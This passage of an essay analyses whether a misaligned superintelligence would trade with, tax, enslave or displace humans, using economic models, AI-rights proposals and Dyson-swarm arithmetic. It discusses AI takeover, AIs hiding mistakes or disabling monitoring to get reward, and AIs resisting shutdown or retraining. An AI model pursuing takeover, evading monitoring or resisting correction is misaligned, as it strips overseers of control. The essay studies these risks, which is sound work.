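Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested that if developers couldn't make AIs reliably safe, they might reduce the danger by building AIs whose demands would take few resources to satisfy. Alex Mallen (2026) of Redwood Research, in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, proposed a similar approach for AIs that have already acquired wants nobody intended. Developers would give an AI nearly everything it wanted that took few resources to provide, as long as they didn't catch it undermining human control.

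For example, an AI might want a high score from the program that grades its work. Developers could give it that score and lose almost nothing. If they refused, the AI's best way to get the score might be to hide its mistakes or disable the monitoring. Mallen compares such wants to hunger, which isn't a noble motive but is compatible with being a good person. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure people don't have to.

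A contented AI would gain less from a takeover and have more to lose if developers caught it misbehaving. It might be more willing to tell them what it wanted. It might also pay more attention to the motives they intended it to have, such as being helpful. That attention would matter most in safety research that people can't easily check. Mallen adds that people may have moral obligations to the AI.

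To set the reward, developers would give the AI a real choice during an ordinary task. It could take a guaranteed reward or a 99 per cent chance of whatever it most wanted that was cheap to provide, with a neutral result if it lost. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two, then give it that reward whenever it appeared to cooperate. If all the AI's wants were cheap to satisfy, it would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success was greater than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep giving the reward. If it were 90 per cent confident of that, it would need a chance of success above about 89 per cent.

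Mallen tried a version of this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly denied having preferences of its own. In one conversation it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, and in another it rejected both options. Mallen isn't sure how far to believe these denials, because an AI might hide preferences it expected its developers to disapprove of.

The plan could also backfire. A government that feeds people who hate it may give them time to organise a rebellion. Mallen imagines an AI whose motives are 90% desire for reward and 10% desire for power. Once it has its reward, the desire for power guides most of its choices, although it still has a reason to avoid getting caught. A contented AI might also work less hard. Mallen accepts that the plan would not work indefinitely, since AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be likely to take control. It would be most useful earlier,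 when AIs could not yet take over but could help people make later ones safe.

### Helpers an AI could not control

An AI that still wanted more might also hold back because it feared what it would have to build to get it. Gans models this with a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. An AI that is stronger than every human and could use even the last available unit of resources ends up with all of them. To examine how an AI would become that strong, Gans starts with one that wants only paperclips and has no power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and can gain power only through a specialist in gaining power.

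Under these assumptions, the paperclip AI has the same problem as its makers. The specialist would want power for its own sake, soon become stronger than the paperclip AI, and take its resources. The paperclip AI would go from making some paperclips to making none, so it never switches the specialist on. It can safely use research AIs that look for better ways to make paperclips, because they can't seize anything and would have the same reason not to build an AI that could. It therefore has to get resources through voluntary trade.

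The paperclip AI might try to design a specialist to seize resources and hand them over. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had enough power or had finished its work, so it would keep accumulating power for itself. The same uncertainty kept Bostrom's AI counting its million paperclips.

The result doesn't hold if an AI can improve itself and keep its goals, and Gans leaves open whether it can. An AI that could make exact copies of itself would have less to fear from them, since they would share its goal of making paperclips. The model also doesn't apply to an AI that is already able to take over, because Gans's AI starts out powerless. And if Gans's AI refused to build the specialist, people might build one themselves.

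Even so, Gans's model shows a gap in the argument about laziness. A lazy AI would benefit from a hard-working servant only if it could trust the servant to obey. If it was no better than people at controlling stronger minds, it would have as much reason as they do to avoid building the servant.

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov suggests that early AIs might delay superintelligence. These AIs could develop technology without essential human help but might not be much more intelligent than the cleverest people. As they became saner than humans, they might take seriously the danger that a superintelligence would share neither humanity's goals nor their own. If influential groups of them managed to enforce a pause, superintelligence might arrive decades after it became technically possible.

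For this to happen, controlling a superintelligence would have to be hard even for AIs that can copy themselves and learn in parallel. If it were easy, Nesov expects they would soon build one that served humanity's interests or their own. The AIs would also need enough influence to stop a reckless company from building one first, and they would have to care whether their successors shared their goals. One commenter on the essay sees no reason to expect them to care, and predicts that they would speed up the research. But an AI with firm long-term goals would have a reason to care, because a successor with different goals would probably not pursue the original AI's. The commenter's prediction is more plausible for AIs that have no such goals and build whatever their developers ask for.

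Such a pause might not leave people in charge. Nesov expects society to keep handing control to AIs in the meantime, and he thinks the AIs' speed and ability to copy themselves would give them the advantage in any conflict.

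## Would a superintelligence gain anything by forcing people to work?

A superintelligence would gain from forcing people to work only if their work was worth more than the resources needed to keep them. Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* puts the human body's power use at 100 watts. People get that energy from food, and crops rarely store more than one or two per cent of the sunlight that falls on them. Solar panels turn about a fifth of it into electricity, so panels on the field that feeds one worker could supply machines with 1,000 watts or more. Workers also sleep, fall ill and may try to escape. An AI whose machines did every task better with the same land and energy would lose by using forced labour.

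Nesov's comparison with farm animals, which suffer because they are useful, relies on this point. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he extends the comparison to conquered peoples and the lower classes of past societies. A technologically mature AI would have no use for people, so it would not have this reason to make their lives worse.

But an AI with no use for people also has no economic reason to keep them. Horses were in that position once motor vehicles could pull loads more cheaply. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) explains in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that horses took up city land and their keepers' time, both of which had become more valuable for other purposes. Feeding them was a smaller problem because food was getting cheaper. Charles Dillon reports in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that the number of horses has fallen by 40 per cent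 worldwide since 1890, and by 90 per cent in Europe. People keep many of the remaining horses for entertainment, and some of these probably live better than cart horses did. They survive because people like them, and Nesov likewise expects humans to survive only if AIs care about them at least slightly.

### Hiring somebody who is worse at everything

Some economists and technologists think people would remain useful even to an AI that did everything better. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at every task. Smith gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than anyone he could hire. He still employs a secretary, because typing would take time away from making investments.

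Smith applies the same reasoning to AI. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce either $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of engineering in an hour. A human doctor produces $200 worth of care in the same time. To complete the example, suppose the doctor could produce only $50 worth of engineering.

| Who does what for an hour | AI's output | Human's output | Total |
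|---|---|---|---|
| AI does medicine, human does engineering | $1,000 | $50 | $1,050 |
| AI does engineering, human does nothing | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| AI does engineering, human does medicine | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

The AI is five times better at medicine, but each hour it spends on medicine costs 2,000 dollars in lost engineering, compared with only 50 dollars for the human. The human therefore has a comparative advantage in medicine, and their combined output is largest when the human sees the patients.

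Technologists often tell Smith that computing power will become so cheap that none of this will matter. He replies that an AI able to produce more would also give up more whenever it did a less valuable task. Somebody would still have to choose where to use computing power, however much there was.

The argument works only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting the number of people. A shortage of computing power would do this, since human brains and muscles don't need chips, but a shortage of energy or land would not, since people need both. Suppose that the energy and land keeping the doctor alive could instead run 25% more AI, which would do another 500 dollars' worth of engineering an hour. Replacing the doctor with that AI would raise the total from 2,200 dollars an hour to 2,500. The doctor would still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but the AI would gain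 more by taking the energy and land.

An AI therefore gains from keeping a person only if that person produces more value than the AI could with the same land and energy. Smith recognises this problem and gives cases where markets have moved resources away from people who needed them. Large farms take most of the water from the Colorado River, which has sometimes left nearby households short, and growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late nineteenth century. When he republished the essay in 2026, he added that the real economic danger of AI was that it would use up land and energy, and called for laws to limit this.

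Steve Newman, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, points out that Smith's argument then relies on politics rather than economics, since comparative advantage no longer protects people if they need a government to reserve energy for them. Smith can reasonably expect governments to do so while people run them. He also assumes that humans own the AIs and receive the profits, which would no longer be true after a takeover.

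*AGI will not make labor worthless*, a more optimistic essay, relies on the same assumption. It argues that people are unlikely to be replaced as horses were, because they are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and so can specialise and trade, and because they will control the wealth that AI creates and spend it on human pursuits. Without that wealth, being different from machines would not be enough to save people, since horses were different from lorries too.

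Dillon objects that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not what anyone will be paid. Every poor person in the world has a comparative advantage in something, yet about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished. He thinks human wages would in theory approach zero if AI labour were cheap enough and easy enough to expand. Yudkowsky imagines trying to sell a cookie to the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. Even if the cookie were worth $77 to Arnault, he wouldn't pay that much if he could buy one for less elsewhere.

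### Trade requires the right to refuse

The economist David Ricardo illustrated comparative advantage with England and Portugal trading cloth and wine. Each country could have made both goods for itself, so each would trade only if it gained. The essay *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* stresses the assumption that each side is free to refuse. Horses never agreed to pull carts in exchange for hay, and they couldn't leave if they disliked the terms.

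The essay then describes a hypothetical dictator of England who conquers Portugal. He would still want the Portuguese to make whatever they were comparatively good at, because that would produce the most cloth and wine, but he could order them to do it. Whether Portugal gained would depend on what he wanted for it.

So if people had a comparative advantage in some task, a superintelligence could have a reason to make them do it without pay. Their usefulness could also keep it from getting rid of them after a takeover. Another essay, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, concludes that comparative advantage would lead an AI to trade with people who already had some protection, but would give no extra security to anyone else.

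### Thompson's models of a strong AI

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even a strong AI with no concern for people would often restrain itself. His AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. He examines four situations, starting with one in which people can still punish the AI.

In that situation, the AI can buy zinc or steal it, and a government can respond to theft by taking back the zinc and, for example, limiting the AI's electricity. The AI would rather steal than buy if it could escape punishment, but not if it would be punished, so it buys if it believes that people will punish theft. Suppose that people lose 8 from a theft and would lose 3 by punishing it. They will punish the AI, so it buys. If they would lose 12 by punishing it, they will tolerate the theft, so the AI steals. Thompson notes that people might sensibly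 tolerate some theft for this reason, as societies tolerate some crime.

Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can't stop the local AI from taking their zinc, but they can move some of their production to another AI's territory. If the local AI takes everything, it gets a large amount once and much less afterwards, whereas people stay if it takes only part. He calls this a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for people by robbing them less. This protects people only if they can move, if some rival would take less, and if the AIs don't agree to keep everybody where they are.

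For the case where people have nowhere to go, Thompson relies on an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. A ruler who expects to keep a country benefits from what it produces later, so he may gain more by taxing his subjects than by ruining them. Suppose an AI that takes everything gets *S* in the first period and *s* in each later period, when people have little reason to produce. If it taxes them instead, it gets *T* in every period. Let *d* be the value the AI places now on one unit in the next period, so that an AI that discounts by a tenth a period has a *d* of 0.9.

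Taxing for ever is worth *T* + *dT* + *d*<sup>2</sup>*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − *d*). Taking everything is worth *S* now and *s* in every later period, or *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*). The AI prefers to tax if

*T*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives *T* ≥ *S* − *d*(*S* − *s*), which rearranges to Thompson's condition:

*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The left-hand side is the output the AI would lose in the next period by plundering, discounted to its value today. The right-hand side is what the AI gives up today by taxing instead of plundering. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 20, the condition becomes 80*d* ≥ 60, so the AI taxes if *d* is at least 0.75.

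| Value of *d* | Taxing for ever | Taking everything at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 120 |
| 0.75 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 280 |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. A long life makes patience more useful, but an AI could live for a billion years and still want only to finish today's task.

The more serious problem is that Thompson leaves out of *s* what the AI could get by clearing the land and mining the zinc with its own machines. He counts only what discouraged people would still produce after being plundered. Since *d* is less than 1, his condition can hold only if *T* is greater than *s*, meaning that people are worth more to the AI as taxpayers than whatever it would have after plundering them. If the machines brought in 60 a period, *d* would have to be at least 1.5, which is impossible, so the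 AI would plunder no matter how patient it was.

Patience could even make an AI more likely to replace people. Suppose the AI gained nothing from the initial plunder and had to wait one period for its machines to start work. It would then choose between 40 per period starting now and 60 per period starting one period later. An AI with a *d* below two-thirds would keep the taxpayers, and a more patient one would replace them.

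In Thompson's last and bleakest situation, the AI has only one chance to take zinc from people and no stake in what they produce afterwards. He borrows the solution from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Because the AI would steal whatever they produced in quantity, people produce only what they need to live on, which makes robbing them a waste of effort. The AI can then ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they have yet to produce. If ignoring them is worth 30 to the AI and receiving the zinc is worth 50, the AI will pay in advance as long as it values the later delivery at 60 per cent or more of an immediate one. People deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

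This threat works if people can refuse to produce, but an AI strong enough to rob them could probably also force them to work by threatening them. People would also have to hold out together, and any group might be tempted to make its own deal. The model also assumes that an AI which ignores people will leave them on their land. That is plausible for bandits who don't want to farm, but less plausible for an AI that could use the land itself.

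### The slave-owner's interest

In his conclusion, Thompson defines enslavement as owning a person's output without paying the market price for it, and treats it as another version of the monopolist's problem. In his account, the AI would be a "rational slave-owner" that would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised what it could take from people over time. He thinks the AI's self-interest would protect people from gratuitous cruelty, since torture can reduce output.

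The word "gratuitous" limits that protection a great deal, because Thompson's argument gives an AI a reason to avoid cruelty only when the cruelty would leave it worse off. A farmer also has a reason to keep hens alive and laying, but may still find that crowding them tightly produces the cheapest eggs. Slave-owners in the Americas profited from their workers' output, and many whipped people to increase it. If an AI could easily replace worn-out workers, it would also have little reason to keep its workers healthy.

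Enslavement and Thompson's taxation therefore make sense for the AI only if human work is worth more to it than the land and energy that the work uses.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but might harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to pollute less. But it is hard to see what they could offer that the AI would want if it could supply itself. They might offer to keep out of its way, provided this saved the AI more trouble than protecting them would cause.

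### What could people make more cheaply than an AI?

Thompson expects human labour to stay valuable. He explains in a footnote that an AI that was better than people at making zinc might still prefer to leave that work to them and use its computing power to plan interstellar engineering. This is Smith's argument about the doctor, and it depends on the AI being short of computing power.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, examine that condition using the example of an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its computers with robots, but controlling the robots would take computing power away from the search for primes. If chips were scarce and energy plentiful, it might hire people to maintain the computers and pay them in vaccine formulas. But if energy was scarce, every human worker would use up some of what the AI needed most.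 They write that it would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

They think that a more powerful AI might have less reason to do this, because it could build fusion reactors and then be limited by chips again rather than energy. Smith also expects chips to remain the tighter limit. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, and notes that energy prices have changed little over time.

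Both arguments are more convincing for the next few decades of a human-run economy than for a superintelligence in full control. Rock's law describes factories designed and built by people. Nesov writes that the only long-run limits on a superintelligence are available matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe. Making chips takes matter and energy, so an AI that could make them quickly would eventually run short of one or the other, and people use both. That AI would be much more like Salib and Goldstein's energy-starved AI than the one that hires technicians.

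People might also be bad enough at a job to do harm. Newman observes that most jobs use valuable inputs, and an AI might get more out of the same inputs. A poor driver can wreck a van, and explaining a task to a person might take an AI longer than doing it. One of his readers replied that it could still make sense to use people if the AI had something far more valuable to do. That is true of a slow typist, but less so of a technician who might damage scarce chips. A comment on the post *Comparative advantage and AI* suggests that it would probably take a superintelligence less effort to deprive people of resources than to get useful mental work out of them.

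An AI could also build other workers instead of doing a job itself or giving it to a human. These could be simple robots with cheap chips, or perhaps living workers that ate less than people and made fewer mistakes. If it wanted a trading partner, it could build a better one than a human. Humans would be worth employing or trading with only if they were the cheapest workers that physics allows for at least some job, and evolution did not select them for that.

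Salib and Goldstein suggest a few exceptions. Human hands have more nerves than robots can easily match with sensors, and data for some tasks may be hard to collect. They also speculate that AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer that people do certain things. The first two are engineering problems that a superintelligence would probably solve. The third could last, but it would be a preference for people rather than a need for their labour.

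### Ants, bees and wolves

Grace (2023) argues in *We Don't Trade With Ants* that ants could do many jobs people would pay for, such as cleaning pipes, moving glue into cracks or looking for smoke inside walls. She thinks people who doubt that an AI would trade with humans, often because humans don't trade with ants, are wrong about why humans don't. She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day and might work for the equivalent of five dollars. By her rough estimate, a colony that size could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner charges about 35 dollars an hour.

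We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return. An AI could tell people both. It could also warn people to get out of the way, and Grace thinks that understanding such warnings makes even an unskilled creature more useful than one that can't communicate. If ants could understand an offer of honey in the garden, many people would rather make the offer than poison them.

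Grace shows that a very weak creature can still be useful to a strong one. But she accepts that ants can do things humans can't, while AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually. She expects people to remain useful for some niche tasks for a while. An AI that wants the land permanently and could move people without asking would also gain little from their agreement to move aside.

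Unequal species sometimes help each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander close to their young, and both species apparently benefit, because the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily among the monkeys. People could exterminate honeybees, but they protect them because bees pollinate crops. Someone hopeful about AI might infer that it would look after people in return for some service, or in case it needed one later. Greater ability would make both cooperation and killing easier for an AI, so we can't predict from its strength alone which it would choose.

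But a more capable AI would also depend less on a partner. If a machine could pollinate an orchard for less than it costs to rent hives, farmers would have less reason to protect bees. An AI that wanted to keep people in reserve would need only a small number of them. Even if mutualism lasted, it might resemble domestication, in which some animals, such as pet cats, are treated well and others, such as battery hens, are treated badly.

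### While AIs still need people

Human labour would be most valuable to a misaligned AI before it had machines that could replace human workers. Early AIs will depend on people to build chip factories, repair power lines and run the companies and governments that keep supplies moving. An AI that seized power during this period would be like the one Bales describes, with good weapons but poor robots.

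People could become more valuable just before they stopped being needed. The number of horses rose for much of the industrial age, before engines replaced them. Smith describes an economic model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which human workers remain very useful to machines until machines take over the last task. Wages then fall suddenly, though not to zero. If only a few jobs still required humans, those workers could ask for very high pay, and an AI would have a strong reason to force them to work if it could.

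Thompson's monopolist fits this period best, because the AI would have no machines to replace the workers. It would also want to avoid destroying what it depended on. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* notes that most of the value of a conquered country lies in its people and infrastructure, which take time to rebuild. An AI that killed people to take power would lose that workforce, unless it already had a substitute.

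Whether a superintelligence used force or payment would probably depend on the work. A guard can easily see how much ore a miner has dug, but an engineer who hates the AI can make a chip factory fail in ways that are hard to trace. The AI would have more reason to pay people for jobs like the engineer's. If it could watch everyone closely, it would have less need to pay, but the watching would use computing power, which might still be scarce.

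Forced labour of this kind might not last long, because the most useful thing an AI could make people build is the machinery that would replace them. The danger of enslavement is greatest with an AI that is strong enough to coerce people but still needs their labour, and it would decline as industry expanded.

### Giving AIs the right to make contracts

People would also have the most to bargain with during this period. Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AIs three legal rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue people who harm them. They aim to make people safer, and the proposal doesn't depend on whether AIs have feelings.

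Salib and Goldstein begin with current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. A company that discovers its AI has the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it. The AI then has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein represent this with a table of invented payoffs, where the first number in each cell is the payoff to humans and the second is the payoff to the AI.

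| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each. They could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. A treaty wouldn't solve this, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. On this argument, a promise never to switch AIs off wouldn't solve it either, because people could withdraw the promise as soon as they found it too expensive.

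However, a court can enforce a small contract. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for some computing time, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each such deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, and both can keep gaining from trade as long as neither attacks.

Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of the calculation and say that including it would generally mean more deals were needed. It could also mean that no number of deals would be enough. With discounting, an endless series of deals worth 3 each has a total value of 3/(1 − *d*), where *d* now applies from one deal to the next. This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. An AI that made one deal a day could discount by up to about 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace. If it made one deal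 a year, it would have to discount by less than 0.06 per cent a year. The proposal therefore needs a lot of trade, which they expect, since they imagine billions of agreements.

The model also requires that neither side knows which deal will be the last. If both knew, the AI would have no future trade to lose by attacking after that deal. People would expect this and have a reason to attack earlier, which would give the AI a reason to attack earlier still. Nobody could predict exactly when human labour would stop being worth buying, but both sides might foresee that it would.

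Even when trade is worth more than war, each side does best to attack if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs legal rights would help by showing them that people intend to cooperate. They cite evidence that trade encourages peace between humans. In one randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. The findings suggest that trade gives people a stake in peace, but neither group in either case could cheaply replace the other.

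AIs could use property rights to buy weapons, influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs the rights to improve themselves, reproduce or keep their activities private. They would also make the other rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous. They argue that the rights would still reduce the danger overall, because an AI's decision to fight depends on whether it would gain more by fighting than by trading, not only on whether it would win. That seems right for AIs that people can still police. Salib and Goldstein agree that an AI with nothing to fear from a war and nothing to gain from trade would have no reason to cooperate.

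Their simplest bargaining example shows how people's position would weaken as AI grew stronger. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 per cent by fighting. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. The AI should therefore accept anything over 40 per cent, so people could hold out for almost 60 per cent. The other rows of this table apply the same calculation to stronger AIs.

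| AI's chance of winning | Resources destroyed by war | AI's expected share from war | Most that people could get by bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 95% | 20% | 76% | 24% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

People who bargained early could ask for more, but the AI would have to keep the agreement after it had become strong enough to break it. Salib and Goldstein mention one way to deter it from breaking the agreement, a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources the AI valued if it took over. This would work only while the AI could neither disable the system nor easily replace what it destroyed. People would also have to build a system designed to destroy resources they depend on, and trust that it would never go off by mistake.

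## What would it cost a superintelligence to leave humans alone?

Once a superintelligence had machines that could do every job better than humans, people would use more resources than their work was worth. It could still leave them alone, but it would give up the sunlight that falls on Earth and the planet's matter and energy, and it would lose time by expanding more carefully. We can estimate most of these losses with simple arithmetic.

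### The sunlight that falls on Earth

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled the distance *d* to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*<sup>2</sup>. Earth blocks a disc of that sphere with an area of π*r*<sup>2</sup>, where *r* is the planet's radius. Earth's share of the light is therefore

π*r*<sup>2</sup> / 4π*d*<sup>2</sup> = (*r*/2*d*)<sup>2</sup>.

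Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky uses this figure in his essay on sunlight.

That tiny share is still a lot of energy by human standards. *Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher 2026), an essay on how AI could change the amount of suffering in nature, puts the Sun's output at 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts and the amount Earth receives at 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts. Humanity's energy use equals about one part in 9,000 of what Earth receives. The bodies of 8 billion people, at 100 watts each, use the equivalent of about one part in 200,000 of what Earth receives.

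If an AI could leave the solar system, Earth's share of the energy available to it would be far smaller. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) estimates that all the stars a civilisation starting from Earth could ever affect have a total power of 4 × 10<sup>46</sup> watts. The sunlight that reaches Earth is about 5 parts in 10<sup>30</sup> of that.

### Leaving a gap in the swarm

A Dyson swarm would have to let Earth's share of the light through as Earth moves around the Sun. Drescher considers a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, based on a 2013 design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. The simplest way to spare Earth would be to leave a ring-shaped gap in the swarm, so that nothing blocked Earth's light at any time of year.

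Seen from the Sun, Earth is 2*r*/*d* wide, or about 0.000085 radians (0.005 degrees). A thin band around the middle of a sphere covers a fraction of its surface equal to half the band's width in radians, so the AI would lose about 4 parts in 100,000 of the Sun's light through the ring. That is nearly 100,000 times the share that reaches Earth, because the whole ring stays open while Earth is behind only one small part of it at any moment.

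An AI could reduce the loss with a moving gap. In Drescher's second design, the collectors have sensors and thrusters, and each one moves aside only when it would cast a shadow on Earth. The loss then falls back to about 4.5 parts in ten billion, but the collectors are heavier and take longer to build.

Both figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is more than a hundred times as wide as Earth, and light reaches us from every part of its face. The beam of sunlight that reaches Earth narrows from 1.4 million kilometres across at the Sun to the width of our planet. At Mercury's distance it is still about 860,000 kilometres across, so the openings would have to be much larger.

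| Opening in the swarm | Loss if the Sun were a point | Loss with the Sun's real size |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ring | 4 parts in 100,000 | 7 parts in 1,000 |
| Moving gap | 4.5 parts in 10 billion | 14 parts in a million |

The AI could avoid the larger losses. Most of the light passing through such an opening would miss Earth, and a second layer of collectors further out could catch that light. The AI could also close the swarm completely and use mirrors to send Earth its usual light. With good enough engineering, it would lose little more than the light that lands on Earth.

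### What would happen to Earth without a gap?

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines take apart Mercury, using power from the first solar collectors to mine material for more. The swarm of collectors grows exponentially and is finished after 31 years. Drescher calculates that people on Earth would notice almost nothing for the first 27 years, and that most of the sunlight would disappear in the last two or three. Photosynthesis would stop. Drescher expects the surface to freeze within months, though the oceans would take centuries to freeze.

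Earth might not freeze, however. The swarm would have to shed its waste heat, and according to a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Earth would by default receive about as much energy from the swarm's infrared radiation as it now receives from sunlight. The planet would then be dark but warm. Plants would die either way, and so would people who depended on them.

The waste heat also means that a gap in the swarm might not be enough to keep people alive. With both its normal sunlight and the swarm's infrared, Earth could receive up to twice as much energy as it does now. A planet's absolute temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it absorbs, so doubling the power would raise the temperature by about 19 per cent, or roughly 50°C. The AI would have to point its waste heat elsewhere or shield Earth from it, which the commenter thinks would take few extra resources.

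Putting the swarm beyond Earth's orbit would let sunlight reach Earth but trap the heat. The science broadcaster Mark Thompson reports in *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* on a study that found a large sphere of solar panels would heat Earth by 140°C. A partial swarm at about twice Earth's distance from the Sun would warm Earth by less than 3°C, but would collect only 4 per cent of the sunlight. An AI that knew no better way to protect Earth would have to give up the other 96 per cent. The tiny figures for sunlight therefore apply only if the AI can control where its heat goes.

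The superintelligence would also have to maintain the gap that lets sunlight reach Earth. Collectors break down and drift, and Drescher notes that a swarm built to spare Earth would gradually start to block its light without upkeep.

### Earth as raw material

An AI could use Earth's energy and matter as well as the far larger supply in space, which people often cite as a reason to hope it would leave Earth alone. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an indifferent AI would have reason to use the biosphere, meaning all the living things on Earth, if extracting its energy took less energy than it yielded, even though the Sun has far more.

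An AI would probably have the most reason to burn the biosphere for energy early in its expansion, when it had few other sources. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules. That is more than 30 years of humanity's present energy use, so it could be worth having for an AI whose industry was still mostly on Earth. A finished Dyson swarm would collect as much energy in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

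Earth's nuclear fuel would be more valuable. Drescher calculates that fusing all the deuterium (a form of hydrogen) in the oceans would yield about as much energy as the Sun gives off in half a day. The uranium and thorium in the continents would add roughly another half-day's worth.

The planet is worth more as matter. Earth makes up about 3 parts in a million of the solar system's mass, nearly all of which is in the Sun, but half the mass of the four rocky planets. An AI that wanted rock and metal close to the Sun would give up a lot by leaving Earth intact, but it wouldn't need Earth to build the swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg's design uses half of Mercury, and Drescher thinks thinner mirrors would need less than a hundredth of that. For an AI that could reach other stars, Earth would be one planet among those orbiting at least 10<sup>21</sup> stars.

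An AI worried about a rival superintelligence would also have to guard the people it left alive. Suppose it guarded each person with computers and robots that used a megawatt, 10,000 times the power of a human body. Guarding 8 billion people would then take about 2 parts in 100 billion of the Sun's output, less than a twentieth of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

### The cost of going more slowly

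Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research both think the largest drawback of leaving humans alone would be delay. An AI that expanded as fast as it could would start on Earth, where the factories, mines and power stations already are. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how AI could transform the physical economy, describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories. Keeping the planet habitable would mean holding this process back or moving it into space sooner.

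Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and a planet can only lose more heat by getting warmer. Drescher estimates that industry releasing 1 per cent as much energy as Earth gets from the Sun would warm the planet by about 0.7°C. Human energy use would have to double between six and seven times to reach that level. By the same reasoning, about 14 doublings from today's level would bring the surface to the boiling point of water, even ignoring the extra warming from water vapour. If the AI's industry doubled its energy use every month, Earth would go from 0.7°C of warming to boiling oceans in seven or eight months.

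Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. Redwood Research guesses that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Neither guess comes from a detailed model, but a short delay is plausible. An AI that kept its industry on Earth below the 1 per cent level would still have nearly a hundred times humanity's present power supply. Even if it wasted nine-tenths of that power, it could lift about 7 billion tonnes of equipment off the planet in a month and continue expanding on the Moon or Mercury.

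The value of a month depends on the AI's goals. An AI that doesn't discount the future might mind a delay only because cosmic expansion puts some galaxies out of reach in the meantime. Ord calculates that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach anything within about 16.5 billion light years. That radius shrinks by about one light year each year, and because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the reachable volume shrinks by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion each year. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about 3 galaxies out of 20 billion.

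Spacecraft would travel more slowly than light. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, they could reach only about a fifth of those galaxies, close to the 4 billion given earlier. But the proportion lost each year would be almost the same.

This AI would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion by waiting a month. That loss is more than a billion billion times Earth's share of the same universe's starlight, so delay matters far more than the gap in the swarm. Stars would also burn fuel while the AI waited. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so this would roughly double the loss for stars like it. It would add far less for small red stars, which burn for trillions of years.

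Ord concludes that humanity has no need to rush into space. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster. The same would be true for a patient AI, which might spend more than a month just testing its probes.

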